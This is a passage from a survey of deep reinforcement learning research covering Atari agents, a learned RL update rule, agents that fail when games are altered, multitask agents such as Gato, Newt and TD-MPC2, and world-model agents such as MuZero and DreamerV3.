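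In their own experiments, Feigenbaum and colleagues could run only two updates per step. Under this limit, BBF had an interquartile mean of 84% of human level. Widening its network to about five times the size reduced this to 72%. They then averaged the value estimates of five ordinary-sized BBF networks, so that the networks' errors partly cancelled out. This agent, MeanQ-BBF, reached 96% but took about eight times the computing time of a single BBF. It beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games, and with five runs per game, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

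Agents that learn a model of the game, such as EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3, also do well with little play. By late 2026, the best methods were roughly level with the human tester across the middle half of results, after about as much practice as the tester had. This is a large advance on older agents, which needed weeks or years of play. But a method can have an overall score near 100% and still play many games very poorly. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives scores for five methods on this benchmark, which can be converted to percentages of human level using the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). DreamerV3 scored about 680% in Boxing, but none of the five got beyond 14% in Alien or 13% in Amidar.

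The choice of games also helps. Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. That description fits Private Eye, one of the 26, rather poorly, but it does exclude Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. The tester is also a lenient standard for speed of learning, as the newcomers studied by Tsividis and colleagues showed.

### A learning rule that researchers did not write

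All these agents use update rules that people designed. An automated search might find better ones, and it would also reduce the suspicion that researchers have gradually fitted their algorithms to Atari by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether such a search could replace ideas as basic as the value function. Five years later, another group led by Junhyuk Oh published a much larger attempt, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, in *Nature*. The project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works.

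An ordinary agent updates its weights using a fixed formula, such as the squared error in DQN. Oh and colleagues replaced this formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and outputs the loss that the agent reduces. The agents also make some predictions that the researchers gave no meaning, and the search determined how they were used.

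The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is useless as a learning rule. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment. The researchers estimate how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, change it in the direction that helps, and repeat. Over time the rule becomes a fast and effective RL algorithm. Some of the predictions that had no assigned meaning become forecasts of large rewards and of how random the agent's choices will soon be.

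Oh and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, using only the 57 Atari games. Without changing it further, they used it to train agents in two new collections, the 16 environments of Procgen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the search and found a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the text-based dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. According to the project page, the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, worked in environments that look nothing like Atari, and improved as the search included more varied environments.

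Success on Crafter is better evidence of a general method than another Atari record, because the rule was not tuned on Crafter. It is less clear that this is the best way to search for a learning rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note a severe lack of comparisons between approaches. Simple hand-written rules also remain strong outside Atari. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid used a generic training loop and modest computing power to train an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players of an online strategy game.

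When Oh and colleagues call their tests on new environments "zero-shot", the term applies only to the learning rule, Disco57. Every agent still started with an untrained network and learned its environment through trial and error. As with DQN, training an agent on one Atari game with Disco57 does not teach it to play NetHack.

### What agents do when the game changes

Testing what an agent has learned requires changing the game after training. Blüml and colleagues did this by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran, since the games' source code is not public. Their collection has more than 200 variations on 33 games, and they tested agents on about 30 of them. Each pair of scores below gives an agent's typical score in the original game and then in the changed one. PPO and IMPALA are RL methods that adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest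 estimated value.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | Agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
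| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The drops have different causes. In Pong, DQN and PPO went from winning easily to losing heavily once the opponent's paddle no longer tracked the ball. A common diagnostic method, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice, would not have exposed this, because it highlights the ball and both paddles, as it should for a competent player. In Breakout and Boxing, a new colour ruined the agents' play even though the rules and movements stayed the same.

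In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who must rescue her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, the way to the joey was safe, but agents trained with PPO and IMPALA scored nothing. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to fight rather than rescue the joey, which was arguably a reasonable response to their rewards. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) separates the two aims by scoring agents on the main goal in each game's manual as well as on points.

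Some changes did little harm or even helped. DQN and IMPALA scored far more in Star Gunner when the flying enemies stood still, and IMPALA coped fairly well with the changes to Pong and Space Invaders. The variations have no common scale of difficulty, so the average drop depends on which ones the testers include. Human scores are a useful check on difficulty. People mostly did better on the changed games, and their scores fell noticeably only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze and fatigue may have played a part.

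Giving agents the positions and types of objects instead of raw pixels solves part of the problem. When Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, changes of colour hardly affected them. One kind, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, and someone has to adapt the object descriptions to each game.

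### Training on varied levels

A good defence of the agents is that their training never required them to generalise. Throughout DQN's training in Pong, the opponent's paddle was a reliable guide to the ball, so an agent that used it earned as much reward as one that watched the ball. Nothing in that training favoured watching the ball, which people consider correct because they have seen many other balls and paddles. On this view, the failures come from training on a single fixed game and are weak evidence against the learning algorithm.

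The reply is a fair defence of the algorithm, but making it means accepting the criticism of the agents. Blüml and colleagues also note that the 2015 DQN article described the task as having to "generalize past experience to new situations".

If lack of variety is the cause, training on many of Procgen's generated levels should help. Cobbe and colleagues, who created Procgen, reported in 2020 that agents trained on a small set of levels overfitted badly. Training on more levels narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new ones, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. A person rarely needs thousands of levels to understand how a platform game works.

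Varying the training levels also prepares agents only for the things that vary. Blüml and colleagues cite an experiment by di Langosco and colleagues (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game from the same family where the player must reach a coin. The training levels differed, but the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to handle new obstacles but had learned the wrong goal, because going right had led to the coin in every training level.

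Some transfer can occur even without deliberately varied training. Lintunen and Machado took two skills Wayfarer had learned when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and ran them in rooms it had never entered. One skill still climbed down ladders, the other still moved towards ropes, and both avoided skulls. These are selected examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, and the new rooms belong to the same game. But they suggest that parts of an agent's behaviour can still work in new places even when its policy as a whole is fragile.

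Training a specialist remains an excellent approach for a game that developers know in advance. In *AtariBench* (2026), RL agents trained separately for each game ranked first on 14 of 16 games against current vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). The episodes lasted only 30 seconds and had no sticky actions, conditions that suit specialists. The agents were also 16 separate networks, each trained for a long time. Like Agent57's 57 wins, this result is strong evidence that one method can produce many skilled players, but it can't show that any of them is a generalist, because no single network had to play a second game.

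## Can one network perform hundreds of tasks?

In 2022, DeepMind published a single network that could perform hundreds of tasks, most of them at least half as well as a specialist. Since then, researchers have trained networks on hundreds of tasks partly by trial and error. A specialist usually still does better than these networks on its own task when both have had the same amount of practice. Training on many tasks has been more useful as preparation for a new task, at least when it resembles some of the old ones.

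### Gato

The 2022 network, Gato, is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with about 1.2 billion weights. It uses the same weights to caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Language models work with sequences of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted all the other data, such as images and actions, into the same kind of sequence.

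Each piece of text becomes a whole number below 32,000, and each joystick press a whole number below 1,024. For a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the software squeezes the value into the range from −1 to 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 upwards. A torque of zero falls in the middle of the range and becomes token 32,512. The software cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a list of numbers that takes a token's place in the sequence.

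One moment of play is then a run of observation tokens, a separator and the tokens for the action. Gato learned by predicting each token $s_l$ from the ones before it, which means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

The factor $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato learned to predict what a player did but not what the screen would show next.

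The formula contains no reward, because Gato learned purely by imitation. For the simulated tasks, it imitated recordings of specialist RL agents, and Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. At test time, the researchers started each run with part of a successful recording of the same task, and Gato continued from there without being told which task it was.

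Reed and colleagues count 604 tasks, though their list of control datasets adds up to 596. Many are closely related, including 254 in the three-dimensional mazes of DeepMind Lab and 110 in four versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies balance, swing or run. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters. The threshold matters a lot. In Meta-World, a set of table-top tasks for a simulated robot arm, Gato passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks, 80% on 35 and 90% on only three.

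The researchers kept four tasks out of training to test how well Gato could learn new ones. In early trials, putting a demonstration of a new task in the prompt did not significantly improve performance. Gato's memory holds only 1,024 tokens, and a single image can take up more than a hundred. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million weights, on demonstrations of each held-out task. They compared four starting points: training on all the other data, training only on tasks from the same group, training only on images and text, and no earlier training.

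For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a Meta-World assembly task, earlier training on all the data worked best, and earlier training on only the same group of tasks came second. In a DeepMind Lab foraging task, earlier training on the same group alone brought the network close to the maximum score. In the Atari game Boxing, no earlier training helped, although Gato's data included dozens of other Atari games. The network that started from random weights seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

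### The Multi-Game Decision Transformer

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), published the same month as Gato, describes a network that learned from bad play as well as the good play that Gato copied. The network, the same 41-game one that Xu and Lee wrote about, has 200 million weights. Its training data were 4.1 billion steps of play, recorded as DQN agents learned each game, from their clumsy first attempts to their best play.

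Plain imitation of such data would reproduce a mixture of good and bad play. The researchers avoided this by adding the return to the sequence. For each moment, the network sees the screen and predicts the return from there to the end of the episode, then the action, then the reward. It thereby learns which actions go with high returns and which with low ones. At test time, the software first picks a return $R$, giving preference to high values:

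$$\log P_{\text{pick}}(R) = \log P_\theta(R \mid \text{history}) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{constant}$$

The network then chooses an action that fits this return. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10. Suppose returns range from −20 to 100, and the network assigns a return of 20 a hundred times the probability of a return of 80. The extra term multiplies the odds of 80 against 20 by $e^{5}$, or about 148, so the agent now picks 80 about one and a half times as often as 20. A return that was a million times less likely than the alternatives stays rare, because the extra term can shift the odds by at most a factor of about 22,000. The agent therefore favors high returns, but only those the network rates as plausible in the current situation.

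The network's interquartile mean score over the 41 games was 126% of human level, while play in the recordings averaged 101%. It beat plain imitation in 31 games. Agents trained on a single game each still did better, and Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run.

They then fine-tuned the network on five held-out games, including Pong and Space Invaders, using a million recorded steps from each. Every method pretrained on the 41 games beat an agent that learned the new game from scratch with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a version of Q-learning for recorded data. One of the pretrained methods also used CQL, so at least part of the advantage came from the earlier games rather than a better algorithm. But this did not test exploration, because the recorded steps came from DQN agents that had already explored the new games.

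Later generalist agents often start from a model already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, which handles simulated robots, navigation, video games and user interfaces. In one simulated task it picked up objects in unfamiliar rooms 83% of the time, more often than an RL policy that had access to the simulator's exact state. Such results are weak evidence about what RL can learn on many tasks at once, because so much of the agent's ability comes from imitation and from the original model.

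### Why learning one task can damage another

Lee and colleagues had much less success when one network learned all 41 games by RL. A network that learned from its own play reached a median of 68% of human level. Larger networks trained with CQL on recorded play did no better than small ones.

One reason is interference, in which learning one task damages another. Suppose a single network controls a simulated two-legged walker and has to learn to run both forwards and backwards. Each task has its own loss, and the gradient of a loss gives the rate at which it rises as each weight increases. For two of the network's weights, let the gradients be:

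$$g_{\text{forwards}} = (2,\ 1) \qquad g_{\text{backwards}} = (-2,\ 1)$$

Lowering the first weight improves running forwards and harms running backwards, as a weight that makes the body lean one way might. Lowering the second weight improves both, as a weight that affects balance might. Each training step moves the weights against the sum of the gradients, so for a small learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta L_{\text{forwards}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{forwards}} \cdot (g_{\text{forwards}} + g_{\text{backwards}}) = -\eta\,(2 \times 0 + 1 \times 2) = -2\eta$$

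The same calculation gives the effect of other arrangements. Negative numbers are improvements, in units of $\eta$.

| Arrangement | Forwards loss | Backwards loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | −5 | −5 |
| One network shares both weights | −2 | −2 |
| Same, but with the backwards loss multiplied by three | +4 | −12 |
| Separate first weights, shared second weight | −6 | −6 |
| Shared network trains on running backwards only | +3 | −5 |

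Sharing both weights slows learning on both tasks, because the gradients cancel out in the first weight. If running backwards has a larger loss, perhaps only because its rewards are larger numbers, it dominates the update and running forwards gets worse. But when the tasks share only the weight on which they agree, both improve faster than they would alone, because data from both tasks trains that weight. A good multitask agent would share the useful parts of the network and keep the conflicting parts separate, but nobody knows in advance which parts are which.

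Interference is harder to control in RL than in imitation. Q-learning computes its targets from the network's own estimates, so damage to a task's estimates also spoils its later targets. A damaged policy then collects worse data. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the mixture of data keeps changing as the agent improves at some tasks and not at others.

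### Remedies for interference

One way to prevent the imbalance in the table's third row is to put rewards on a common scale. Lee and colleagues reduced every reward to −1, 0 or +1, but this makes large rewards indistinguishable from small ones. TD-MPC2, an RL method for continuous control tasks such as setting the torques on a robot's joints, keeps more information about the size of rewards. It sorts rewards and returns into bins on a logarithmic scale, where 1,000 is only about three times as far from zero as 10, and trains the network to predict the right bin. A wrong prediction then has a limited effect on the weights, however large the reward.

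Another remedy is to tell the network which task it is doing. Otherwise, an agent at a simulated desk might be unable to tell whether to open a drawer or push a button, because the scene can look the same for both tasks. In *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), the network receives a task embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts separately for each task. Tasks such as opening and closing a door ended up with similar embeddings. The grouping followed the robot's body and the objects more than the goal, which makes sense if most of what tasks can share is physics.

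Larger networks have more capacity to represent tasks separately. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 networks of five sizes on the same 80 tasks. The average score out of 100 was 16.0 with one million weights, 49.5 with 5 million, 57.1 with 19 million, 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. They see no sign that performance has levelled off, but the last increase made the network more than six times larger and added only 2.6 points. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) achieved significant gains by enlarging the network that estimates returns. They also warn that a larger network may simply need more data unless something else in its training helps it learn useful features.

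Another approach is to design the network so that conflicting tasks can use different weights. In a mixture of experts, a small router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. ScaleZero, the agent in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), uses this design. In a comparison of designs on eight Atari games, the mixture of experts consistently did best, and fewer of its neurons stopped responding during training. Inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity for further learning. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) applies modular design to the part of the agent that predicts the game, and compares one multitask network with single-game agents on the 26 games of Atari 100k.

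Researchers can also edit the gradients directly, for example by removing the part of one task's gradient that opposes another's. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) introduced a test bed for comparing such methods with ones that change the network or the learning algorithm. Experiments on older benchmarks took impractically long, which was part of the reason for building it.

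### From TD-MPC2 to Newt

TD-MPC2 agents plan with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and take the first action of the best plan. Hansen and colleagues first trained a separate agent on each of 104 tasks, using the same settings for all of them, much as Mnih and colleagues had done with DQN on Atari. They then trained one network with 317 million weights on 80 tasks, 50 from Meta-World and 30 from the DeepMind Control Suite.

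That network learned from 545 million steps recorded by 240 single-task agents, whose behaviour ranged from random to expert, and took no actions of its own during training. Unlike Gato, it used the recorded rewards to learn which actions were valuable, so its training was still RL. Its score of 70.6 is an average of success rates and scaled rewards, not a comparison with people.

Two years later, the same researchers added trial-and-error learning. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduced an agent called Newt and a benchmark, MMBench, with 200 training tasks in ten groups. The largest groups are 49 Meta-World tasks, 36 tasks from the robot simulator ManiSkill3, and 27 Atari games. Other tasks include mazes, a lunar lander, and 19 tasks from a new set of arcade games. The simulated bodies range from a point on a plane to a four-legged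 robot, and every task has a written instruction, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location."

Newt is small, with 20 million weights, and trains on all 200 tasks in about 11 days on one consumer graphics card. In most experiments it receives up to 128 numbers describing the situation rather than an image of the screen. For Atari, these numbers are the contents of the console's memory. Newt uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to embed each task's instruction, rather than learning an embedding for each task. Instructions raised the average score from 0.371 to 0.438 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple task numbers worked equally well on the training tasks, but they give the network no information about a task it hasn't seen.

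Newt also relies on imitation. Hansen and colleagues trained a TD-MPC2 specialist for every task and recorded between 10 and 40 demonstrations from each, 4,020 in total. Newt uses them in four ways:

- It learns from the demonstrations before it starts to act.
- In the first 12% of training, its planner leans towards what it learned from them.
- They make up half of the data in every update.
- A term in the policy's loss penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones.

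Each use helped on its own, and the combination worked best. After 100 million steps of its own play, Newt had a higher average score than two other RL methods that also trained one network on all 200 tasks. In Atari and two other groups, however, it often did no better than a network that only copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the tasks in these groups have too little in common; many Atari games, for example, share little except the joystick.

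### Does training on more tasks help any single task?

Hansen and colleagues compared Newt with the specialists that had supplied its demonstrations. Newt trained for 100 million steps across 200 tasks, or half a million steps per task. The table gives average scores for Newt and the specialists after half a million steps per task, and the specialists' scores after full training, which lasted about 5 million steps.

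| Group of tasks | Newt, 100,000 steps per task | Specialists, 100,000 | Newt, 500,000 | Specialists, 500,000 | Specialists, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Meta-World | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Box2D (walker and lunar lander) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
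| Atari | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| All 200 tasks | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

After equal practice, the specialists scored well above Newt on average, 0.65 to 0.44, and led in all ten groups. Newt led in a few groups early on, when each task had had only 100,000 steps. Sharing across tasks may explain that early lead, but so may the demonstrations, which only Newt had. The demonstrations came from fully trained specialists, which had used about a billion steps between them. If those steps count towards Newt's total, Newt needed far more experience than the specialists it was compared with.

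Interference probably explains part of the gap. Newt's Atari score did not improve between 100,000 and 500,000 steps per task, while the specialists' score nearly doubled. But Newt was also trained with less computation. It makes 0.075 updates per step of play, compared with TD-MPC2's usual one, though its updates use larger batches of data. Two hundred specialists at TD-MPC2's usual size of 5 million weights would have a billion weights in total, fifty times as many as Newt. A larger network with more updates might close some of the gap.

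Gato's results support the same conclusion. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of Gato's size on only 51 Atari games, it beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato did so in 23. In the seven games where the Atari-only network did not beat the average human, the agents that produced its training data had also been below human level. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so Gato's weaker play could reflect less practice as well as interference from other tasks. Either way, training on several hundred other tasks did not make up for the loss. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet benefit fully from sharing one network across tasks.

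ScaleZero is the best evidence that sharing one network across tasks need not lower performance. On 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, its single network matched and often beat 18 separate agents trained with UniZero, the method it builds on, and its median score was higher. These tasks have similar physics, and some use the same body, so the network can reuse more of what it learns than it could across unrelated Atari games. This suggests that the penalty for sharing depends on the tasks and the network's design.

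Obando-Ceron and colleagues investigated which parts of an agent like Newt matter most. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict the next situation, the reward and the end of the episode, but it does not plan. The predictions serve only to develop useful features inside its network, which it then uses to estimate returns. In all ten groups of MMBench tasks, MR.Q matched or beat Newt within 10 million steps. When one network trained on all 200 tasks, MR.Q led early, with 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two agents finished at a similar level.

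The researchers also removed the part of the network that learns these features. In one group of tasks, the number of independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the network's features fell from 89 to 21, and many more neurons became inactive. This fits their view that prediction helps a shared network keep tasks separate. But the simplified agent still matched or beat Newt in the four groups where they tested it, so some of MR.Q's advantage must come from something else. Because these experiments compare one multitask agent with another, they show that Newt's design can be improved, but not that a better design would match specialists.

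### Does it help on tasks the network never trained on?

The evidence is more favourable on learning new tasks. Hansen and colleagues tested Newt on 20 held-out tasks, without demonstrations. Before any practice on them, its average score was 0.192, against 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, it reached 0.868, while agents that learned from scratch reached 0.480. TD-MPC2 had shown a similar benefit on a smaller scale. A network trained on 70 tasks scored about twice as high as a new one on each of ten held-out tasks after 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes in the Control Suite.

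The held-out tasks belong to the same broad families as the training tasks, so these results are evidence of transfer between related tasks. They don't show that Newt could learn an unrelated game faster. The zero-shot score of 0.192 is also far from competence, and the way Newt responds to instructions suggests that its understanding is shallow. When told to push an object whose name was not in its training instructions, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the name with "cube", a wrong but familiar word, success rose to 21%. When the task was to pick up an object, the same replacement reduced success from 10.5% to zero. Newt had seen only one fixed instruction per task, which gave it little basis for learning what words mean.

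MR.Q transferred somewhat better than Newt in a separate test with 28 held-out tasks. After 10 million steps of training on the other 200 tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 before any practice on the held-out tasks, and Newt scored 0.09. After 200,000 steps of fine-tuning, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55, and MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Both agents had already trained on many tasks, so the test compares the two methods but doesn't measure how much that earlier training helped.

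It is less clear that the number of tasks is what matters. An agent trained on 200 tasks has also had more practice than a new agent, and a few well-chosen tasks might have prepared it just as well. Separating these explanations would require varying the number of tasks while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Gato's four held-out tasks come closest to testing the value of variety. The wider data helped in two of them, made no difference in a third and did not help in Boxing. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) assembled 160 control tasks to study the effect of the number of tasks, but drew them from only three familiar collections.

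Hansen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that general use of such models on new tasks would probably need several orders of magnitude more tasks than existed. The number of tasks has grown slowly since then. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduced a successor to MMBench with far more recorded play, 427 hours of video, but only 210 tasks, ten of them held out. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind but still lists multitask transfer as an open problem.

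### Adding tasks without losing old ones

Newt's 0.868 comes from 20 separate copies of the network, each fine-tuned on one new task. Hansen and colleagues measured how well each copy learned its new task, but not whether it could still do the original 200.

There is good reason to expect a network to lose some of its old skills when it trains only on a new one. In the last row of the walker example, a network that can already run forwards trains only on running backwards. Each step improves the new skill by 5 units and worsens the old one by 3. When the training data includes both tasks, the training loss for running forwards penalizes such changes. Without that penalty, the network may gradually forget how to run forwards.

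The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep old recordings in the training data. Newt does a version of this by keeping demonstrations of all 200 tasks available throughout its main training. But storing and replaying old data takes more storage and computation with every task the agent learns. TD-MPC2's fine-tuning started with an empty memory, so its updates included no data from the 70 earlier tasks.

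*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) addresses this problem with the same family of agents. It takes TD-MPC2 networks trained on 70 tasks and adapts each to ten new tasks at once, starting from the old network's features. The goal is to learn the new tasks faster while largely preserving performance on the old ones. This is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning because one set of weights must perform all 80 tasks at the end.

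## What do agents gain by learning a model of their world?

A world model predicts what the environment will do next, given the agent's actions. DQN has no such model and only estimates how valuable each action is. An agent with a world model can compare actions without trying them. TD-MPC2 and Newt do this when they choose an action, by predicting where each option leads. An agent can also do it during training, by practising on predicted experience instead of in the real environment.

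Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. Some agents use a language model to write a game's rules as a program. What an agent gains therefore depends on what its model predicts and how the agent uses the predictions.

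### Planning ahead with MuZero

AlphaZero looked ahead in chess, shogi and Go by applying the rules, which its developers had supplied. MuZero, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a substitute for the rules. Its model has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

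The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$, which is a block of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action $a^k$, $g$ predicts the reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. For any hidden state, $f$ predicts a policy $p^k$, meaning which moves look promising, and a value $v^k$, the return from there onwards. The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state need not hold enough information to redraw the screen, and the model can leave out visual details that don't help with those predictions.

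To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the present and follows moves that look promising or that the search has seldom tried. It then adds one new hidden state at the end of the path and passes the result back to the start. A path of $k$ moves is worth:

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r^k + \gamma^k v^k$$

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. One move brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 2, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Another brings no reward for two steps but then leads to a state with a value of 5, so it is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and the search will come to visit it more often. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and was more likely to play the moves that the search had visited most.

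The search also improves training. The network learns to predict the moves that the search selects, so the next search starts from better guesses.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041% of human level after 20 billion frames, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, which has no model and used 37.5 billion frames. The advantage was larger after 200 million frames, when a version of MuZero that repeatedly re-ran the search on stored games had a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent without a model.

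Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much of this came from looking ahead. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with 10 seconds per move it played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following its policy without looking ahead. Much of the benefit in Atari therefore seems to have come from better training targets. In Ms. Pac-Man, the only game cited here for this comparison, a version trained by Q-learning without search learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

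### Practising in imagination with DreamerV3

DreamerV3 uses its model only for training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give the core of the model as:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

An encoder, $q$, compresses each observation $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$. A recurrent network, $f$, maintains a state $h_t$ that summarises what has happened so far. A third network predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the agent sees the observation. Other networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the code to keep useful detail.

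Once the model can guess the next code, it no longer needs the game. Training starts from a moment in the agent's stored play. The actor, which is the policy network, picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from each imagined state. Both networks learn from a return calculated backwards from the end of the sequence:

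$$R = r + \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v' + \lambda R'\bigr]$$

Here $v'$ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, $R'$ is the return calculated for that state, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The full formula also drops the second term when the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 300 steps away keeps about 41% of its value, and the critic's estimate has to cover nearly all the reward after the 16 imagined steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead. Its new experience goes into the store, and all the networks continue to train.

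Much of the engineering went into making one set of settings work everywhere. Like TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 puts rewards on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

It also scales large returns down to a standard range but leaves small ones unchanged. When an agent has found almost no reward, the scaling therefore doesn't magnify the noise in its estimates, and the agent keeps exploring.

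With these settings fixed, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, Procgen, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. Each task had its own agent, trained from scratch on a single graphics card. The result is therefore strong evidence that the learning method is general in the same sense as DQN, but over a much wider range of tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, named a single world model shared across domains as a direction for future research.

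The most publicised task was collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which each new world has a different landscape. The player has to gather wood, make a series of tools, smelt iron and then find a diamond underground. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this without recordings of human play or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. The set-up made the task somewhat easier by listing what the agent was carrying and letting it craft an item with a single command. DreamerV3 also needed about 1,400 hours of play, whereas an experienced person takes about 20 minutes.

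Accounts of DreamerV3's reliability differ. Hafner and colleagues report that trained agents find diamonds reliably, as measured by the share of agents that find at least one. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) states that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, and suggests that its recurrent state may not retain information for long enough. Both accounts can be true, since an agent that finds a diamond at some point may still fail in most episodes.

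### Compounding prediction error

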